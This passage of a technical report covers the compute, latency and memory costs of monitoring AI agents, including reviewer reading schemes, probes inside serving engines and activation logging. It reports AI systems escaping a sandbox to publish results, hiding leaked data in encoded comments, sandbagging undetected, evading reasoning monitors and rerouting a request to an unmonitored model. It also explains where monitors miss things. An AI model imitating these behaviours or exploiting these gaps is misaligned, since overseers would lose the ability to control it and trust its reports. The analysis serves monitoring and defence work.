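tokens read = s · r · m(m + 1)/2, where m = n/r is the number of reviews

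Reviewing at every step (m = 200) takes 20.1 million tokens in total, and reviewing every ten steps (m = 20) takes 2.1 million. By the rule of 2N operations per token, a reviewer one tenth the agent's size uses about ten times as much compute as the agent if it rereads everything at every step.

The table applies the same arithmetic to several cheaper arrangements.

| What the reviewer reads | Tokens processed | Overhead at one tenth of the agent's size |
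|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, every step | 20.1 million | 1,005% |
| Whole transcript, every ten steps | 2.1 million | 105% |
| Last ten steps, every step | 1.96 million | 98% |
| Last 20 steps, every ten steps | 390,000 | 20% |
| A 2,000-token summary and the last ten steps, every ten steps | 276,000 | 14% |
| Whole transcript, every ten steps, in 10% of sessions | 210,000 on average | 10.5% |
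| Each token once, with earlier text cached | 200,000 | 10% |

Prefix caching saves the most compute without hiding anything from the reviewer. The engine keeps the reviewer's KV cache between reviews and processes only the new steps. This works only if the start of the prompt stays identical, so the fixed instructions and the transcript have to come first and the question about the latest step has to come last. If the operator puts a changing timestamp at the top, the engine has to reprocess everything after it.

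Caching cuts the number of tokens processed about a hundredfold, but it cuts compute by less because every new token still attends to all the earlier ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model used earlier to illustrate the attention term, total compute falls about 75-fold. At 131,072 bytes per token, as in the first section's example, the cache for the full transcript occupies 26 gigabytes of memory, and a hundred such sessions would need 2.6 terabytes. If an agent waits ten minutes for a program to compile, its reviewer's cache sits idle all that time. If the engine evicts the cache, the next review must reread the full transcript.

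**Summaries** need much less memory. In the table's version, the reviewer writes a new summary after each review except the last, and the 276,000 tokens include this writing. The weakness is that the reviewer has to choose what to keep before the agent's later steps are available. A summary might reduce the first half of a split token to "the agent set a configuration variable". When the second half appears 50 steps later, the summary no longer contains the detail that connects the two halves.

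**Sliding windows** drop old steps completely, but it is easy to calculate which ones. If the reviewer reads the last W steps and runs every r steps, it is certain to see two steps in the same review only if they are at most W − r steps apart. With a window of ten steps and a review every ten steps, the reviewer never sees steps 10 and 11 together. Doubling the window to 20 guarantees that it sees any two steps up to ten apart together, but uses almost twice the tokens. The reviewer would still miss a harmful plan that an agent happened to spread over 50 steps.

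**Sampling** means reviewing full transcripts from only a fraction of sessions. If the reviewer reads 10% of sessions and catches 80% of the bad ones it reads, it has an 8% chance of catching any given bad session and a 57% chance of catching at least one of ten. That may be enough to discover that a model misbehaves repeatedly, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous session.

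The table doesn't count the tokens the reviewer writes, except in summaries. If each verdict takes 500 tokens of reasoning, 200 verdicts add 100,000 tokens. This is negligible next to 20.1 million, but it increases a cached reviewer's total by half. Once an operator has eliminated most of the rereading, the reviewer's reasoning accounts for much of the total, so its length matters more.

### Operations and running time in a small experiment

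Operation counts can differ a lot from running time. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) compared a reviewing model with a probe on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. Their monitors look for loops, drift and stuck reasoning, not harmful behaviour. Gemma worked through six tasks, such as the liar paradox and designing an algorithm, in six steps each. Khan and Khan ran each task three times without a monitor, three with the reviewing model and three with the probe.

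The reviewing model is a second call to Gemma itself. Every two steps, it reads the latest three steps and returns at most 80 tokens, containing a status, a one-sentence reason and, if needed, guidance for the agent. Consecutive reviews share one step, so the model always reads neighbouring steps together, but it can miss a link between steps that are two apart. The probe is a logistic regression on activations from layer 28, averaged over the last ten tokens.

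| Monitor | Share of total running time | Overhead relative to the agent alone | Mean effect on quality score (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model | 11% | about 12% | +0.047 ± 0.658 |
| Probe | 0% measured | 0% measured | +0.471 ± 0.893 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. The second column of the table gives the published figures for the monitor's time as a share of the total time, including the monitor's. As a share of the agent's time alone, 11% becomes about 12%.

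The reviewer and agent are the same size, and the reviewer reads roughly as many tokens as the agent writes, so the 2N rule implies an overhead of around 100%. The measured overhead is much lower, probably because the reviewer's work is mostly prefill and the agent's is mostly decoding. On a busy server, batching makes decoding more efficient, so prefill's efficiency advantage would shrink. The percentages in the earlier table are therefore better for comparing reading schemes than for predicting how many GPUs an operator will need.

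The experiment is much weaker evidence of which monitor works better. The spread across tasks is larger than either average effect, and the model under test also produced the quality scores. The probe's best training run used 35 labelled examples, only ten of which showed degraded reasoning. In cross-validation, it ranked a degraded example above a normal one 84% of the time. In the later run that accompanied the six-task comparison, only three of 32 examples were degraded, too few to calculate that score.

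The probe's labels also came from the reviewing model, so the probe was trained to imitate the monitor it was compared with. Khan and Khan suggest turning monitoring off for structured tasks such as algorithm design, where they report an average effect of −0.29 for the reviewing model and zero for the probe. But their results for the two structured tasks average −0.03 and +0.37, respectively. They call the work a feasibility study, and its overhead figures are more useful than its advice on when to monitor.

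### Monitoring lag and exposure

The number of actions an agent completes before an asynchronous reviewer reaches its verdict is

exposure = action rate · monitoring lag

In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began to review the alert. An agent that takes six actions a minute would complete 108 actions in 18 minutes.

The lag includes the wait for the next review as well as the review itself. Suppose the reviewer runs every ten steps and takes 30 seconds, during which the agent completes three actions. If the agent does something harmful at step 1, it completes nine more actions before the review starts and another three before the verdict arrives. Reviewing every step would reduce those twelve actions to three. Without a cache, this would increase the reviewer's reading almost tenfold. With a cache, the reviewer reads each token of the transcript once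 at either interval, so reviewing more often only adds the compute for more questions and verdicts.

Some actions matter far more than others, so the count is only a rough guide. In another incident described by OpenAI, the long-running model was supposed to post the results of a public benchmark only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, and the model did so after getting around its sandbox. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts, which a verdict after the upload could not undo. However, the model had first spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, so a reviewer with a ten-minute lag would have had time to stop it if the reviewer had recognised the early attempts. It is more useful to compare the lag with the time from the first visible sign of a problem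 to the first irreversible action.

OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before its external monitor intervenes. The monitor can automatically pause or end many conversations, but some requests through the Responses API, the company's interface for developers, carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each of these requests, but it can't connect them into a trajectory, and reviewing steps together is what makes it useful for agents. It also can't pause the conversation and can only alert the customer, so the exposure to harm also depends on how quickly the customer reacts.

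### What OpenAI has disclosed about cost and detection

OpenAI has published no cost, lag or detection rate for the monitor it built for its long-running model. When it replayed a small number of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

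Public information about the compute used by Astra's monitor is almost as limited. Neither the system card nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a figure for it. The newsletter thezvi relays an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company has shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems, without saying how much. The only public figure is the average of about 20% mentioned earlier, published without the reviewer's size, the review interval or the share of text that the engine caches.

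By the arithmetic above, if the 20% refers to operations, a reviewer one fifth of the agent's size that reads every token once would fit, as would one a tenth of the agent's size that reads every token twice. A reviewer that rereads the transcript at every step of a 200-step session would fit only if it were about 500 times smaller than the agent. If the 20% refers to GPU time, the reviewer could be larger, because models read tokens faster than they write them.

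#### Less revealing reasoning

A reviewer can only use what the agent writes down. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a suite that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. The score, g-mean², is the share of bad cases a monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Astra scored lower than Sol with monitors that read only the reasoning, and with full-context monitors at most output lengths. This is mainly because Astra's reasoning is shorter and more often empty. The gap narrows when the two models reason at similar length.

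Astra did better than Sol under action-only monitoring, but partly because its concealment was easier to spot. In one test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. UK AISI estimates that, without it, Astra can solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. The estimate for Sol is 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Shorter written reasoning reduces the compute needed to review each transcript, but only by giving the monitor less evidence.

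Monitoring only a model's reasoning is less reliable when the model has a reason to hide it. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and measured how often monitors caught the successful attacks. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught all of them at first, but substantially fewer once a message told Astra that such a monitor was present, even though nobody had asked Astra to evade it. Some of the attacks contained no reasoning. A full-context monitor still caught every one because the actions were incriminating enough.

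Deliberate underperformance leaves no such evidence. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on software tasks and to avoid detection. The first layer of its production monitor, which reads the full trajectory, caught 2.1% of cases. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the same monitor caught almost no underperformance by either Astra or Sol, even when the instructions did not mention hiding it. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. It also stresses that these models were following instructions to misbehave, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in its ordinary tests.

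Developers may be able to recover some of the lost evidence through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training a model to keep its reasoning informative about its output, without using feedback from any monitor. Excluding monitors is sensible because training against a particular monitor could teach a model to evade it. The method substantially restored monitorability in test models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a model like Astra.

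#### More reasoning by the reviewer

An operator could also let the reviewer reason for longer before each verdict. OpenAI's results for Astra don't show how much this would help, because the company varied how much the agent reasoned but, in its main tests, kept the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly the same high level of reasoning effort.

The failures suggest that more reasoning would help the reviewer catch some cases more than others. In one sabotage test, Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change as a narrow, permitted experiment. A specialised monitor saw the whole trajectory but didn't find it suspicious enough to flag. More reasoning might have helped, since the evidence was in the transcript. It would help much less when an agent gives a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test without showing any reasoning. Before allocating compute to longer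 verdicts, an operator would need to run the reviewer at several effort levels on the same labelled transcripts and see which missed cases it recovers.

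## Running probes and other interpretability tools inside the forward pass

A linear probe needs almost no arithmetic, but the code that connects it to the model can slow down every request in the batch. Blum and colleagues measured this slowdown with NNsight and TransformerLens, two frameworks that researchers use to read and change a model's activations. Adding a fixed vector to one layer's activations increased the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight, 443% with TransformerLens, and 1.2% with the team's own system, ORIGAMI. The addition itself takes negligible computation in any framework, so nearly all of the difference comes from how each framework inserts its code into the forward pass.

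A probe only reads activations, whereas steering changes them to alter the model's behaviour. Both face the same obstacles, so measurements of steering give a rough idea of a probe's overhead.

### Why a small hook slows every request

Without CUDA graphs, launching kernels can take up a significant share of decoding time. The problem grows as GPUs get faster, according to *Foundry* (2026), a paper on starting serving engines more quickly.

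According to the documentation of SGLang, another open-source serving engine, a CUDA graph cannot contain certain operations, including branches that depend on the data and any step where the CPU and GPU have to wait for each other. A simple probe hook does both when it copies a score to the CPU and uses an "if" statement to compare the score with a threshold. For a long time, SGLang's only workaround was to turn CUDA graphs off entirely, even if the operator was monitoring just one request. Yu and colleagues found that the time per output token rises five- to eightfold when hooks also copy every layer's activations to the host computer.

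vLLM is strict in a similar way. It compiles the model's code before recording it, and *GraphMend* (2025) explains that the compiler must be able to turn the code into one unbroken graph. A single piece of Python that it can't translate is enough to make this fail. The setting that lets such code run, according to vLLM's documentation, turns off both the compiler and CUDA graphs.

Leaving CUDA graphs on can be worse for safety. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), a post by SGLang's developers, notes that ordinary Python doesn't execute during a replay. A hook that worked in testing could therefore stop running in production without an error message, and the model would serve requests at full speed without the probe running.

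Hooks can also undo kernel fusion, which combines several kernels into one and keeps the intermediate values in the chip's fast memory. If a tool needs one of those values, the engine has to split the kernel and write the value to main memory. FlashAttention is the extreme case because it never stores the attention scores.

Python hooks have usually slowed prefill less than decoding. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a decoding batch of 31 tokens can be padded with one dummy token to use a graph recorded for 32, but prompts vary so much in length that engines commonly process them without graphs. An operator whose probe reads only prompts, as Google's does, could therefore lose little speed by using a Python hook if the engine still used graphs for decoding.

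That advantage is shrinking, because SGLang now uses graphs for prefill too. It records the pass in segments and runs any incompatible function as ordinary code between them. The function's result goes into a buffer at a fixed address, where the next segment reads it. On a 120-billion-parameter model processing one request at a time, prefill ran 1.70 times as fast with segments as without graphs, and 1.93 times as fast with one complete graph. The segmented version therefore took about 14% longer than the complete one. SGLang uses these breaks mainly for attention, but a developer could put a probe in one. Breaks probably slow decoding proportionally more, because each pass is shorter and the pauses take up a larger share of it.

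### How ORIGAMI puts a tool into the graph

ORIGAMI is a modified version of vLLM that makes the tool part of the recorded graph. Blum and colleagues first surveyed 20 published methods for reading or steering a model's activations. They found that four properties describe how each method connects to the model: whether it reads or writes, under what condition it acts, which part of a layer it uses and which layers it covers.

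A developer declares these in a few lines of Python. One of the paper's examples makes a model refuse certain requests. The tool compares the activations at layer 12 with a "condition" vector. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it adds a "refusal" vector to the activations at layers 15 to 23. A library of 15 GPU kernels performs the calculations, and developers can add their own.

Before the engine starts, ORIGAMI's compiler inserts calls to these kernels into the model's code. It rejects a tool that refers to a part the model doesn't have, or one that would act on a condition before computing it. Each tool gets its own area of GPU memory, where the kernel at layer 12 writes its decision and the kernels at layers 15 to 23 read it. The CPU doesn't need to read the decision, so the engine can record the whole sequence as a normal CUDA graph.

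The graph then contains the same kernels for every request, although the operator may want different tools for different users. ORIGAMI handles this with a bitmask, a table with one bit for each request-tool pair. Before each pass, the engine fills in the table for the current batch. Each kernel reads the bits for its tool and acts only on the rows whose bit is 1. The table stays at the same address, so the engine can change its contents without recording the graph again. The table also matches rows to users.

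Results such as probe scores stay on the GPU until the pass ends. The engine then copies them to the CPU at a point where the GPU and CPU already synchronise for scheduling. A score usually takes a few bytes per request, far less than the raw activations.

### Recovering attention scores

For tools that need attention scores, ORIGAMI replaces FlashAttention with a modified kernel called FlashInspect. Each token divides a total attention weight of 1 among itself and the tokens before it. The weight on token c is

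p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where S_c is the raw score for token c and the sum runs over all the tokens it is competing with. FlashAttention reads these tokens in blocks and keeps a running total of the sum. It knows the final weights only after the last block, by which time it has discarded the individual scores.

After each block, FlashInspect divides exp(S_c) by the running total and keeps every token whose share is at least a threshold τ. Because the total can only grow, a token's share can only fall as more blocks arrive, so any token that finishes at or above τ must have passed the test when the kernel first read it. A second kernel then calculates the final weights and removes the tokens that have fallen below τ.

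Suppose τ is 0.3 and the exponentiated scores are 1 and 1 in the first block, then 8 and 10 in the second. After the first block, each token has half of the total, so the kernel keeps both. The second block raises the total to 20. Its two tokens have shares of 0.4 and 0.5, so they also stay. The first two tokens' shares drop to 0.05 each, so the second kernel removes them.

Because each token's attention weights add up to 1, at most 1/τ of them can be τ or more. With a threshold of 0.01 and a text of 16,000 tokens, the final list has at most 1.6 million entries for each attention head in each layer, compared with 256 million in a full table. The temporary list has to be larger because it includes tokens that will later drop out, and ORIGAMI reserves 16 times the final maximum for it. If the temporary list overflows, the kernel marks the result as incomplete. No overflow occurred in the team's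 tests, but an operator would still need a rule for handling requests that cause one, because an attacker might look for prompts that fill the list.

Blum and colleagues tested FlashInspect on Llama 3.1 8B with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. Reading the scores reduced throughput by 5.2% and increased the time between tokens by 4.9%. Computing the scores a second time instead reduced throughput by 19.9% and increased that time by 22.7%.

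A threshold doesn't suit every tool, because many small weights can add up. Attention Tracker, for example, looks for prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document tries to override the operator's instructions. It adds up the weight that selected heads give to those instructions and treats a low total as suspicious. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that runs this method by saving the intermediate vectors needed to recompute attention. Its sample configuration covers 41 heads and only the last token of the prompt. This requires one row of the attention table per head, so recomputing these scores should add far less overhead than the 19.9% Blum and colleagues measured.

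### Overhead with CUDA graphs and without them

The main ORIGAMI experiment tested nine tools, one at a time. Eight of them ran on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. The ninth steers the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so it ran only on Mixtral. Each run sent 250 prompts at once to keep the engine fully loaded, with 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens per prompt. This test suits a compute budget because it measures how much capacity the operator loses at peak load.

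Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. A probe on one layer caused one of the smallest losses, and steering at every layer caused the largest. Qwen3 ran slightly faster with some tools than without any, which the researchers traced to an accidental change in memory layout. Differences of a fraction of a percent between tools may therefore mean very little. The experiment measured only speed. Where no published steering vector was available, the researchers used random ones, which require the same computation but do nothing useful.

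The comparisons with other frameworks, all for steering on Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that using CUDA graphs matters more than the choice of framework.

| Framework | How the tool runs | Increase in average gap between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI, one layer | Inside the CUDA graph | 1.2% |
| EasySteer, simple steering | Inside the CUDA graph | Close to ORIGAMI |
| EasySteer, simple steering | Between segments of the graph | Up to 68% |
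| EasySteer, four different tools | Without CUDA graphs | 148–510% |
| NNsight, one layer | Without CUDA graphs | 154% |
| TransformerLens, one layer | Without CUDA graphs | 443% |

EasySteer, a steering framework built on vLLM, is the most informative case because it appears in all three modes. It matches ORIGAMI when it runs inside the graph, but that mode doesn't support probes or conditional steering.

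*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reported much smaller losses. Steering all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced batch throughput by 12.3% on short outputs and 6.5% on long ones. A slow baseline may explain much of the gap. It produced 68 tokens per second for a single request, or one about every 15 milliseconds, although the GPU, an A6000, could read the model's roughly 3 gigabytes of parameters in about 4 milliseconds. The baseline was probably already launching kernels one at a time, so adding Python code to it would not have made much difference. Blum and colleagues measured their slowdowns against vLLM with CUDA graphs on, so their figures are closer to what an operator would lose.

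The NNsight figure may also not hold for newer versions. *vLLM-Lens*, a post introducing another vLLM plug-in, reports a test of reading activations from one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. The plug-in was 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, but still about 20% slower than vLLM alone. In a provisional test, an NNsight version still in development matched the plug-in on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. TransformerLens is slower partly because it uses a general-purpose model library, which the post describes as about ten times slower than vLLM even without interpretability tools.

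Other developers have moved towards fixed buffers and recorded graphs. Version 1 of IBM's plug-in runs its reading and steering inside the CUDA graph by default. One of its examples is a probe that reads the last token of an agent's prompt and estimates whether the agent's next action will follow an injected instruction. In *Introducing*, a post about Neuronpedia's interp-engine, Lin (2026) says that the company uses its vLLM-based engine in production and can read or change activations at 34 places in a model. The engine's fastest mode saves time partly because it uses more GPU memory, which leaves less space for users' requests.

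### Switching tools while the system runs

An operator may want a tool available for investigations without running it every day. In an ordinary engine with CUDA graphs, adding or removing a tool means restarting the engine and recording the graphs again. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up, found that recording time grows in proportion to both model size and the number of batch sizes. Blum and colleagues measured restarts of 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3 32B, with recording taking about 70% of that time. During a restart, the engine can't serve requests, and those already in progress lose their KV caches.

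ORIGAMI records all the installed tools once, then switches their kernels on and off inside the existing graphs between passes. Blum and colleagues say that switching a kernel takes microseconds. They also say switching is a thousand times faster than a restart, which would mean about 28 milliseconds for the smaller model. Both could be true, because a tool may have several kernels in each of many recorded graphs. Users would not notice either delay.

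In one test, six tools ran together on Llama 3.1 8B, and one was switched off every 200 seconds. With all six active, throughput was 9.7% below plain vLLM. Six separate losses of 1.84% would compound to 10.5%, so the tools don't seem to interfere with each other much. Operators can add up the individual overheads of small tools to get a reasonable first estimate of the total.

Inactive tools may still slow serving slightly, although Blum and colleagues conclude that they add no overhead. Throughput rose from 6,815 to 7,435 tokens per second as the tools became inactive, but if 6,815 is 9.7% below plain vLLM, plain vLLM should reach about 7,550. The remaining 1.5% gap may be noise, or it could come from split kernels, since the researchers acknowledge that ORIGAMI doesn't restore fused kernels when a tool is inactive.

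### Sparse autoencoders and the KV cache

Probes take up very little memory, but sparse autoencoders can take up a lot. In its simplest form, a sparse autoencoder turns one layer's activations into a much longer list of features by computing

features = ReLU(W · x + b)

where x is the activation vector, W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, b is a learned constant for each feature and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes most features to zero for any given token. One of the few that remain might respond mainly to home addresses, for example. During training, a second matrix reconstructs x from the features, but a monitor that only reads the features doesn't need it.

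Each row of an autoencoder's matrix W works like a separate linear probe. For a model with a width of 8,192, a probe on one layer has about 8,000 weights and takes 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If the autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the model's width, W has 131,072 rows and about 1.07 billion weights, which take 2.1 gigabytes. The GPU has to use these weights for every token it checks.

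In the ORIGAMI tests, running an autoencoder on one layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1% across the four models. Running autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8% and reduced throughput by as much as 29.9%. The loss comes partly from the extra computation and partly from having less memory for the KV cache.

The experiment from the first section, in which five autoencoders took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, separates the effect of their computation from the effect of their memory use. Blum and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs and gave every request 6,000 tokens of input and 6,000 of output to put pressure on the cache. Switching off the autoencoders' kernels increased the rate of completed requests by 12%. Freeing their memory added another 20% by letting the engine run about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

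A rough calculation supports this result. By the KV cache formula, Llama 3.1 70B needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 81,920 on each of four GPUs. The 11.5 gigabytes therefore hold about 140,000 tokens, or roughly 8,800 blocks of 16. In the experiment, the cache grew by about 10,000 blocks, from about 20,000 to 30,000. Returning the memory would have made much less difference with short conversations or light traffic, because the cache would have had space to spare.

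Moving the memory is difficult because a recorded graph uses fixed memory addresses. ORIGAMI solves this with virtual memory, which separates the addresses a program uses from the physical memory behind them. At start-up, it reserves extra addresses at the end of each layer's KV cache and leaves them empty. When an operator switches an autoencoder off, ORIGAMI copies its contents to the CPU's memory and assigns the freed GPU memory to those empty addresses, without changing the graph.

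Switching the autoencoder back on means reclaiming the extra memory, which may by then be full of users' requests. ORIGAMI interrupts the newest requests first, since they have the least work to repeat, and packs the remaining cache together to free whole blocks. In the test, it interrupted 15 requests, while a simpler method would have interrupted all of them. The operator gains the most capacity from switching the monitor off when traffic is heavy, but that is also when switching it back on disrupts the most users. It therefore matters who controls the switch. If the monitor has to run all the time, its budget should include the cache space it takes up as well as the processor time.

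### Limits of the prototype

ORIGAMI is a research prototype that its developers tested on A100 GPUs, which are several generations old. On newer GPUs, kernels finish sooner, so the penalty for launching them one by one would probably be larger. ORIGAMI's own overhead could change in either direction. Users also have to decide by hand where tools attach in each new model architecture, although ORIGAMI's developers found this fairly easy.

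The prototype doesn't strictly isolate one tool's memory from another's, and it doesn't check whether a developer's own kernel is safe to run in a CUDA graph. A faulty kernel could overwrite another monitor's scores or the model's activations. Blum and colleagues say a production system would need both protections. Without them, an operator would have to review every custom kernel as carefully as the serving engine.

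ORIGAMI also can't run different tools on requests that share a cached prefix. A request that runs with steering stores keys and values computed from the altered activations, so a request without steering that reuses them is also partly steered. A newly enabled probe can't read cached tokens, because the engine doesn't process them again and so produces no activations for them. This matters most for agents, since most of each agent request is usually cached. For a probe based on a running average, the engine could store the latest average with the cached prefix, which would take only one extra number, but this works only if the same probe was already running when the engine first processed the text. If an operator switches on a probe halfway through a suspicious session, the probe would have to start from the next new token, or the engine would have to process the whole conversation again.

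## Recording text, actions and internal states

An operator needs a record of an old conversation to run a new monitor on it. A minimal record contains the model's input and output tokens. A fuller one adds the agent's actions, the monitors' verdicts and perhaps the activations from each layer. Activations take up about 100,000 times as much space as tokens, so keeping them affects the budget far more than any other logging choice.

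### How much space each record needs

For every token, each layer produces a vector called the hidden state, which becomes the next layer's input. In a model with 40 layers of width 5,120, the dimensions of Microsoft's Phi-4, the hidden states at two bytes per value take up

40 · 5,120 · 2 = 409,600 bytes per token

At 5,000 tokens a second, recording internal states produces about 2 gigabytes of data a second, or about 400 kilobytes per token. A token identifier, which is the token's number in the vocabulary, takes only four bytes.

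| Record | Bytes per token | One day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, all 40 layers | 409,600 | 177 TB | 32,000 TB |
| Hidden states, one layer | 10,240 | 4.4 TB | 810 TB |
| Hidden states, five layers, every tenth token | 5,120 on average | 2.2 TB | 405 TB |
| Token identifiers | 4 | 1.7 GB | 316 GB |
| One probe score per token | 4 | 1.7 GB | 316 GB |

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) sampled five layers at every tenth token to study how 11 models' activations change during long reasoning. Even with this sampling, the archive takes up about 3 terabytes, mostly hidden states and data derived from them. Saving the states slowed generation substantially and was the project's main computational burden. The method works better for a study of long-term trends than for a monitor, which could miss a harmful phrase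 of a few tokens that falls between two samples.

Probe scores take much less storage than activations. Recording a score for every token only doubles the size of the token log, and it lets an investigator see exactly where in a conversation the scores rose. But to find out what a different probe would have detected, the operator needs the activations, either saved at the time or recomputed later.

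### Copying activations off the GPU

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib at the University of Maryland to save activations without stalling inference. The developer inserts capture points into the model's code before the engine records its CUDA graphs. Each capture point is a GPU kernel, so it runs on every graph replay without Python.

The kernel copies the activations into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the system fills and then reuses from the start. It also writes a 64-byte note with the location and length of the data into a second ring, which the CPU can read with little overhead. A CPU thread monitors this second ring and, once enough data has accumulated, copies the data to the host computer in one large transfer while the GPU continues running the model.

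At this point the data are bytes that don't show which conversation they came from. Before each pass, DMI-Lib therefore queues labels in the order the capture points will run, each giving the request, token range and shape. The CPU matches the labels to the bytes as they arrive, splits the data by request and sends them to a database. If a model runs on several GPUs, each GPU keeps its own ring and tags its records so the operator can join them later.

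Yu and colleagues tested the value of the GPU ring by replacing it with Python-style capture. The overhead of a single step rose from 1.36% to 21.63% in prefill and from 5.05% to 63.67% in decoding. Nearly all the increase came from slower computation, because the engine could no longer replay its CUDA graphs.

The ring takes memory from the KV cache. In one test with a 14-billion-parameter model, a 2-gigabyte ring reduced the largest possible batch from 124 requests to 116 with compiled code and from 183 to 180 without compiled code. In the worked example, a ring of that size would fill in about a second, so it can absorb a short burst but not a sustained overload.

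#### Measured overhead

DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% overhead when it recorded seven sets of activations per layer for offline batches of 500 chat requests. On the same task, ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34.0% to 59.8%, and NNsight added 54.1% to 71.2%. These runs used Hugging Face's general-purpose library. The online tests on vLLM are a better guide for an operator because a faster engine produces activations more quickly.

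In those online tests, DMI-Lib saved the hidden states of every layer, with an average overhead of about 6% under moderate load. At up to 16 requests a second, it added less than 10% to the time per output token. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, that time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. Sixteen requests of typical length would produce roughly 3 gigabytes of hidden states for this model, so at 16 requests a second DMI-Lib was moving more data per second than the worked example requires.

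The comparison with IBM's vLLM Hook is less reliable. Yu and colleagues report that, even at one request a second, the plug-in made the median time to first token 10 to 15 times as long as with plain vLLM. The times they give are 152–252 milliseconds with the plug-in and 12–34 without it. The model that took 34 milliseconds therefore slowed by a factor of at most 7.4, so the 10-to-15 range can't be right for every model. The slowdown was large either way, because each hook made the model wait for a copy and prevented the use of CUDA graphs.

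It also applies to version 0 of the plug-in. Version 1 keeps CUDA graphs on, and Ko and colleagues call its decoding overhead small but give no figure. Nobody has published a comparison with DMI-Lib.

DMI-Lib's main overhead figures exclude writing to disk, because the researchers kept the database in memory. In the separate disk test mentioned in the first section, writing to disk lengthened the run by less than 5%. By the same arithmetic as above, that run produced at most about half a gigabyte a second, a quarter of the rate in the worked example, even if it saved the model's scores for every word in its vocabulary. The test supports saving activations to disk for a small model or a sample of traffic, but an operator would have to measure the overhead at higher rates.

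### Two policies for overload

If the GPU produces data faster than the link can carry it, a larger ring buffer only delays the problem. The operator can first reduce the volume by choosing fewer capture points before the run starts. DMI-Lib leaves unused points out of the CUDA graph, so they take no time. Yu and colleagues tested this on prefill alone, because prefill produces activations fastest. The overhead was 12.9% to 31.6% with a small set of capture points, and 575% to 726% with all 325, which include full tables of attention scores.

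A runtime policy handles any remaining overload. Under the completeness policy, DMI-Lib stalls the model until the ring has space, which preserves every record but makes users wait. Under the best-effort policy, the model keeps running and DMI-Lib drops the observations of some requests. Before each pass, the CPU writes a short list of which requests to keep, and the capture kernel copies only their rows. The list can change without changing the graph.

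In the overload test from the first section, best effort cut the overhead from 692% to 55.8%. The answers themselves were unaffected, but the activations of the dropped requests were lost. The running times give a rough idea of how many. Without dropping, the run took 7.92 times as long as with no recording, and with dropping it took 1.558 times as long. If the link was the bottleneck in the first run and no faster in the second, the second run had time to transfer at most

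1.558 / 7.92 ≈ 20%

of the original data. At least four-fifths of the observations were therefore probably lost.

DMI-Lib has two built-in rules for choosing which requests to drop. One drops the newest requests, so that the oldest, which will probably finish soonest, have complete records. This is sensible for research but risky for security, because an attacker who arrives during a burst of traffic is among the first to go unrecorded. The other rule keeps requests that match a pattern, such as a list of identifiers. An operator could use it to keep recording sessions that a probe has already escalated. The ordinary log should list the requests that DMI-Lib dropped, so that an investigator doesn't mistake missing data for a quiet session.

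#### When low overhead means no recording

Low overhead can mean that a recorder has stopped working. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes probes that added up statistics on the GPU inside CUDA graphs on a 7-billion-parameter model. At full rate, they cut throughput by 52.8% and raised the 99th-percentile time to first token by 138.6%. In a lighter, sampled configuration, the overhead vanished because the probe had been left out of the graph and recorded nothing during the workload. The run still passed the acceptance test, which found data from all 28 layers, because the engine had produced those data at start-up, before it captured the graphs.

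A related bug is harder to spot. If the CPU counts the samples while the GPU adds up their values, the count freezes when the engine records the graph, but the sums keep growing. Every average then comes out too high, with no error message.

*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a safeguard against the first problem. Its capture kernel writes the current step number next to the activations. Before a monitor uses the activations, the system compares this number with the expected one. If they differ, the capture didn't run, and the affected requests receive a fixed refusal. An operator who only wants to know about gaps could log the mismatch instead.

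### Storing tokens and recomputing activations

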